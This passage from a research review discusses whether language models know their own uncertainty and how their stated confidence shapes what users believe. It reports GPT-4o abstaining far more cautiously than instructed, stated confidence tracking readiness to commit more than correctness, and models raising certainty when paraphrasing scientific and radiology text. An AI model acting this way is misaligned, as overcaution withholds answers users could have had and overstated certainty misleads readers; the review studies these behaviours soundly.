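This is good evidence that most of what models report is a shared sense of difficulty, but it doesn't rule out some private knowledge. The pairwise test uses a single yes or no per question, so it would treat a model with 55% confidence and one with 95% confidence as equally confident, since both would answer yes. The 20 repeated judgements avoid this problem, but the comparison then favours the collective opinion, because averaging over many models removes noise. The models also made their judgements before answering, and ratings of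 a finished answer may draw on more information.

The fine-tuning results also leave open whether models have access to their own uncertainty. GPT-4.1 mini learned to state confidence that matched its accuracy, but it could have done so by learning which kinds of questions it tends to get wrong. Researchers could test this by checking whether its ratings predict its accuracy better than another model's ratings do.

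### Testing self-knowledge without self-reports

A model's stated confidence may only imitate how people express theirs. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) therefore adapts experiments in which animals can skip a trial when they are unsure.

In the Delegate Game, a model is shown how a teammate did on earlier questions. To maximize the team's score, it must choose whether to answer each new question or pass it to the teammate. A model with access to its own confidence should delegate the questions it would get wrong. But a model could also delegate based on how hard a question looks, so Ackerman controlled for features such as topic, length and, for some models, the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

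Many models were still more likely to delegate questions they had got wrong in an earlier test. But the correlation that remained after these controls did not exceed 0.3 for any of 17 models on any of four question sets. It reached nearly 0.5 when Ackerman replaced correctness with the spread of the model's token probabilities, a more direct measure of uncertainty. Surface cues were often at least as influential, and sometimes misleading. For example, several models delegated questions with numerical answers more often, although they were better than average at them. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped its team beat the better of the two players, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the question sets.

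The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. Ackerman told the model that its previous answer to a question was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asked for a different one. In a control condition, the model was told only that the answer had been lost. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as much as they should have. Only three OpenAI models, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, had results on both question sets that couldn't be explained by guessing, picking implausible options or answering more randomly.

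Ackerman found stronger effects in newer models, so the ability may be growing. But the controls in the Delegate Game mostly account for how hard a question looks or how hard people find it. They don't account for how hard it is for language models in general, so some of the remaining correlation could come from the shared sense of difficulty that Moran and Whiting found.

### Confidence as readiness to commit

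Even if a model uses an internal state when it rates its confidence, that state may not be an estimate of whether its answer is correct. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked eight models to answer questions and rate their confidence. Later, Kumaran showed each model its answer and had it choose between giving that answer to a user and saying "I don't know". Kumaran told the models about this choice only after they had rated their confidence.

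Kumaran computed two AUCs for the same ratings, one for predicting the later decision and one for predicting correctness. The AUC for the decision was 0.16 higher on average across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and rating format. For token probabilities, the difference was close to zero.

A gap like this could arise even if confidence were only an estimate of correctness. If a model withholds every answer it rates below some cut-off, its ratings will predict its decisions perfectly, even if they predict correctness poorly. To rule this out, Kumaran took the four models that had answered without reasoning first and removed the part of their stated confidence that their token probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUC of 0.64, but it did not predict correctness (0.49).

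Gemma 4, an open model from Google, gave its answers before it saw the prompt about withholding them. Its activations just after an answer predicted whether it would later withhold that answer (AUC 0.94) much better than they predicted whether the answer was correct (AUC 0.66). This is some evidence that models can evaluate their answers before anyone asks them to.

Kumaran interprets stated confidence as reflecting how ready the model is to commit to its answer. The data also fit a simpler description, in which the model is mistaken about which answers are correct and applies the same mistaken view when it rates an answer and when it decides whether to keep it. Someone who wrongly believes an answer is right will both rate it highly and stand by it. Kumaran accepts that a subjective estimate can be inaccurate and still count as confidence. Under both interpretations, the ratings reflect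 something real about the model, but users who treat them as the probability of a correct answer will be misled.

### Using confidence to decide what to do

Metacognitive control is the use of confidence to guide behaviour, such as deciding whether to answer, look something up or ask for help. People do this when they write down an appointment they might forget. Steyvers and Peters see similar offloading in models that use search engines and calculators, though a model could call a calculator routinely, without being unsure.

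In March 2026, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues looked for a causal link between models' confidence and their behavior in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each, then asked the same questions again with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o's token probabilities from the first round predicted when it would abstain in the second. The effect of these probabilities was about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, its wording or the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia. In all four models, stated confidence further improved predictions of abstention, even though it was a poorer guide to correctness.

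When GPT-4o could decline questions, it declined 56.6% of them, but its accuracy on the rest was only 69.1%, up from 63.7% when it had to answer every question.

The researchers also told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a given threshold. For GPT-4o, the threshold at which it would abstain half the time was roughly

T₅₀ = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

with both quantities in per cent. At 80% confidence, this comes to about 46%. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have switched at 80%. GPT-4o did respond to both its confidence and the instruction, but it was much more cautious than it had been told to be.

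For the causal test, they added a "high confidence" or "low confidence" direction to Gemma 3 27B's activations as it answered. Abstention ranged from 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. The way they built the direction partly explains this large effect. They took the difference between questions where the model strongly preferred an answer over abstaining and questions where it only slightly preferred one. Adding that difference should make the model abstain less, whether or not the difference represents confidence more generally.

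Kumaran's later experiment with Gemma 4 is more convincing on this point. Kumaran derived the direction from confidence ratings that the model gave before it was told it could withhold an answer, and removed the part shared with token probabilities. Pushing Gemma 4 towards low confidence along this direction still made it abstain more often.

Steyvers and Peters hope that better metacognition will eventually help models learn. People use their sense of what they don't know to decide what to study, and curiosity may reflect a drive to reduce uncertainty. Some AI algorithms already select their own training data in a similar way. Changes in confidence could also act as a learning signal when there is no feedback on whether an answer was right.

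These are suggestions rather than results, and they depend on what a model's confidence reflects. If it reflects only which questions are hard for language models in general, a model using it to choose what to study would focus on those questions and miss its own particular gaps. If the model is confident in any answer it would stick to, its confidence would give it little reason to revisit its most persistent mistakes.

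## How stated confidence affects what people believe and decide

People who use a chatbot rarely see its token probabilities or consistency scores, so they have to judge an answer by its wording. The wording can mislead them even when the model's implicit confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues measured how much of that confidence reaches users in a 2024 study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025.

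### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

The 301 participants were native English speakers living in the United States. For each of 40 questions, they read a model's answer and explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. They did not see the model's implicit confidence. Some judged GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2 on multiple-choice exam questions, and others judged GPT-4o mini on trivia. All three models are now several generations old.

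In the first experiment, 122 of the participants read the models' default explanations. The table compares user confidence with implicit confidence.

| Model | ECE of implicit confidence | ECE of user confidence | AUC of implicit confidence | AUC of user confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.592 |

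The discrimination gap is the difference between the AUC for the model's implicit confidence and the AUC for users' confidence in its answers. The model's implicit confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, while users' confidence did so only slightly better than chance. Both measures concern the same model's answers, so differences in accuracy can't explain the gap.

The calibration gap, the difference in expected calibration error (ECE), was large for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, mainly because users overestimated the models' accuracy. For GPT-4o mini it was only 0.024.

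These figures don't measure how much people overestimate chatbots in everyday use, because Steyvers and colleagues sampled questions across all levels of implicit confidence, which made the test harder than usual. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of 5,000 trivia questions correctly, but only 63% of the 336 that participants saw. Someone who assumed 85% accuracy would have been right about the full set but 22 points too high in the experiment. The sampling probably matters less for the discrimination gap, because GPT-4o mini's implicit confidence had an even higher AUC on the full set, at 0.85, though nobody measured users' AUC there.

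### Hedges and length

The other 179 participants took part in a second experiment. Steyvers and colleagues prompted the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and to give a long explanation, a short one or none. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. Each combination of stated confidence and length appeared about equally often with each question, whatever the model's implicit confidence.

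For all three models, participants were least confident after "I am not sure", more confident after "I am somewhat sure" and most confident after "I am sure". They were also more confident when explanations were longer, but the added length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Steyvers and colleagues infer that people read the explanations superficially and took length as a sign of accuracy.

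The prompts sometimes changed the content of the explanations as well as their tone. When GPT-3.5 was prompted to explain briefly why it was not sure of a correct answer about two colliding carts, it ended by naming a different, incorrect option. Some of the drop in user confidence may therefore reflect worse arguments rather than the hedging.

### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

If users respond to hedges, a model that hedges only when its implicit confidence is low should be easier to judge. Steyvers and colleagues tested a simple rule that chooses the wording from the implicit confidence p:

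- "not sure" if p ≤ θ₁
- "somewhat sure" if θ₁ < p ≤ θ₂
- "sure" if p > θ₂

For GPT-3.5 the thresholds were 0.65 and 0.75, so "sure" meant an implicit confidence above 75%.

Steyvers and colleagues simulated this rule by keeping only the responses from the second experiment whose wording happened to match it, so no participant used a system that followed the rule. In those responses, users' ECE was 0.150 for GPT-3.5, 0.225 for PaLM 2 and 0.111 for GPT-4o mini, all lower than with default explanations. Their AUCs were higher, at 0.694, 0.652 and 0.689, which closed between a third and two thirds of the discrimination gap.

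These results are probably slightly inflated, because Steyvers and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the best scores on the same responses. But the improvement doesn't depend on the exact thresholds. Averaged over all the settings they tried, GPT-3.5's users still had an AUC of 0.649 and an ECE of 0.203. A further experiment with 81 people, in which GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less sure, gave similar results. The simulation may underestimate the benefit in one respect, because participants saw mismatched wording about two thirds of the time and so had little chance to learn that a hedge could be informative.

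In the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose their own answer after reading the model's. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped participants recognize doubtful answers, but it did not improve the answers they chose because they didn't know enough to find better ones. Outside an experiment, a user with doubts could look the answer up, so matching the wording might still be useful.

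### Newer models

No published study seems to have measured the two gaps again with newer models. The closest is *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), which tested how well people could judge answers from DeepSeek-R1. The participants were high school graduates, who were given eight hard maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The model had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Each of the five groups of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation.

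| What participants saw | Correct answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted | Judgements that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |

Guessing would have produced 50% in the last column, so users still found it hard to spot errors. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation really helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and that the model's reasoning was persuasive but not informative. Their figures don't fully support this. People who saw the full reasoning accepted many more correct answers than the answer-only group and about the same share of wrong ones, and they judged answers correctly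 as often as people who saw the two-sided explanation. With about 200 judgements per group, most of these differences could be due to chance.

The evidence better supports a narrower warning, that people can accept wrong answers when they find the model's reasoning helpful. When participants in Palod and colleagues' study found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, but only 55.8% of their judgements were right. The researchers did not measure the model's implicit confidence, so their study can't show whether the discrimination gap has grown or shrunk.

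### When a less accurate AI is the better adviser

Better information about an AI's errors improves a person's decisions only if the person can contribute something the AI does not. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) worked out how much this information helps.

Suppose a person is right 55% of the time and works with an AI that is also right 55% of the time, but whose confidence perfectly separates its correct answers from its wrong ones. Out of 100 questions, she can take the AI's 55 correct answers and answer the other 45 herself, getting about 25 of them right, for a total of about 80. If she instead works with an AI that is right 66% of the time but equally confident in every answer, the best she can do is always follow it and get 66 right.

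Real AI systems fall between these extremes. In Li and Steyvers's model, the AI's confidence scores, converted to log-odds, form one bell curve for correct answers and another for wrong ones. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is d, and

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The person follows the AI whenever its confidence implies that it is more likely to be right than she is. If she is right with probability h and the AI with probability m, their joint accuracy is

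h × [m × Φ(r) + (1 − m) × Φ(r + d)] + m × [1 − Φ(r)]

with r = (logit h − logit m) / d − d / 2, where logit x = ln(x / (1 − x)).

She rejects a share Φ(r) of the AI's correct answers and a share Φ(r + d) of its wrong ones. The part of the formula that starts with h covers the questions she answers herself, and the rest covers those where she follows the AI and it is right.

Suppose h is again 0.55. If the AI has an accuracy of 0.55 and an AUC of 0.99, she rejects 5% of its correct answers and 95% of its wrong ones, and the joint accuracy is about 77%. If the AI instead has an accuracy of 0.66 and an AUC of 0.76, she rejects 17% of its correct answers but only 51% of its wrong ones, and the joint accuracy is about 71%. Li and Steyvers call this an inversion scenario because the less accurate AI leads to better decisions.

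An inversion can occur only if the person can improve on the AI's least confident answers. If she is much less accurate than the AI, she should always follow it, and then only its accuracy matters. This helps to explain why matching GPT-3.5's wording to its confidence didn't improve participants' answers. GPT-3.5 got 52% of the experiment's exam questions right, with an AUC of about 0.75, while people without special knowledge get about 35% of such questions right. The formula gives a joint accuracy of 55%, so even an ideal decision-maker who could see the model's implicit confidence would have gained only about three points over GPT-3.5 alone.

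Li and Steyvers tested the model with 110 people, each of whom worked with one of five AI assistants. In each of 100 trials, participants watched a three-second animation of coloured dots and decided which of four colours was most common. They rated their confidence, saw the AI's answer and its confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, and could then change their answer. At the end of each trial they learned the correct colour. The last column of the table shows the formula's result for someone who is right 55% of the time, the average accuracy before advice.

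| AI accuracy | AI AUC | People before advice | People after advice | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 77% |

Among the assistants with 66% accuracy, higher sensitivity led to better decisions. The assistant with 55% accuracy also helped people significantly more than the three assistants that were more accurate but had lower AUCs. People mostly performed within a few points of the formula's prediction, even though the formula assumes that they know exactly how the AI's confidence relates to its accuracy and always act on that knowledge.

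In an earlier conference paper, *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Li and Steyvers tested the same model on 4,000 simulated pairs of a person and an image classifier. Predicted and simulated accuracy correlated at 0.92. They also reversed the roles and found that a person's sensitivity can make up for lower accuracy in the same way.

It's less clear how often inversions occur with real language models. An AI with 55% accuracy would need an AUC of about 0.90 to match the one with 66% accuracy and an AUC of 0.76. GPT-4.1 mini reached only 0.83 on trivia after training. Across 102 variants of open language models on a reading comprehension test, Li and Steyvers found that more accurate models also tended to be more sensitive, with a correlation of 0.84 between accuracy and AUC, so a user will seldom have to choose between accuracy and sensitivity.

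The formula also assumes that the person is equally likely to be right whether the AI is right or wrong. This is plausible for the dots, since every animation had 150 dots of one colour and 100 of each of the others. It is less plausible for exam questions, because the same questions may be hard for both people and models. In that case, the person can correct fewer of the AI's errors and sensitivity helps less.

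Finally, calibration doesn't appear in the formula because an ideal user can correct for miscalibrated scores. Participants in the dot experiment could learn to do this because they saw the correct answer after every trial, but chatbot users often never find out whether an answer was right. They are more likely to take a stated confidence at face value, so calibration matters more for them than for the model's ideal user. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* compares people's responses to seven artificial advisers with a Bayesian optimum and finds that people can fall short of that optimum even with feedback.

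In *Metacognitive sensitivity*, Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that measures of an AI's sensitivity will be important for deciding when to trust it, because people often trust an AI more when it gives high confidence ratings, even if its answers are wrong. Li and Steyvers also estimate how much sensitivity improves the accuracy of decisions. An AUC could help a user judge whether an AI's confidence ratings deserve any attention, though she would need more than that to decide which answers to accept.

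### Why communication matters for trust

According to Steyvers and Peters, the purpose of a model's confidence is to help people decide when to rely on the model. Colleagues help each other in this way when they say "I'm not sure, check with someone else," which prevents some mistakes even though the speaker doesn't know the answer. Language models rarely express uncertainty, and users may take a missing hedge as a sign that the answer is reliable.

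Steyvers and Peters think non-experts are especially vulnerable to such surface cues. As evidence, they cite *How experts and novices judge other people's knowledgeability from language use* (Bower, Han and colleagues, 2024), which Steyvers co-wrote. In that study, 100 people described pictures and answered trivia questions on the same topics. Another 160 people read the descriptions and judged which of two writers knew more. When these readers saw one description from each writer, they were right 65% of the time.

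Less knowledgeable judges relied on the number of specific statements, whether or not these were true. For example, "Stephen King, the writer of Jurassic Park" contains two specific statements, but the second is false because Michael Crichton wrote the book. A judge who knows this can count the error against whoever wrote the statement, but other judges may be impressed by the detail. A chatbot can produce specific statements on almost any topic, so this cue could be even less reliable for judging chatbots than for judging people.

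Bower and colleagues studied how people judge other people, however, and the evidence on chatbots is less clear. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, users who judged GPT-3.5 had an AUC of 0.600 if they rated their own expertise in a topic above 50%, compared with 0.579 for the rest, and there was no good evidence of a real difference. But these users rated their own knowledge, whereas Bower and colleagues tested knowledge directly.

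Users may also expect an AI to be confident before they read its answer. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* reports that people attribute more confidence to an AI than to a person even when the two perform equally well. A model might therefore have to hedge more clearly than a person to seem equally uncertain.

Steyvers and Peters conclude that researchers need to study how models communicate uncertainty and how people interpret it, as well as improve how well models evaluate themselves. The discrimination gap supports this conclusion. One option is to train models to choose wording that gives listeners the right level of confidence, which is different from training them to state an accurate number.

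Even well-chosen wording can be lost when another model summarizes or rewrites the text. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), Belem, Wu, Steyvers and colleagues had five models rewrite sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. GPT-5.4 mini compared the certainty of each sentence before and after. Its ratings matched the consensus of 129 human judges better than the average individual judge's did.

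When the models paraphrased scientific findings, they changed how certain the findings sounded in 38% to 64% of cases. Rewriting the findings as newspaper reports raised this share to as much as 75%. Most models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. The changes could also build up with repeated paraphrasing. In radiology reports, Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

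Larger models also changed how certain claims sounded, but not all in the same direction. In the newspaper task, Claude Opus 4.7 raised certainty in 32% of cases and lowered it in 24%, while GPT-5.4 raised it in 15% and lowered it in 31%. The average rate of change in this task fell from 64% to 42% when models were instructed to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty. Belem and colleagues did not test what readers believed afterwards, but the earlier experiments with hedges suggest that changing "may" to "is" would make people more confident in a claim without giving them new evidence.
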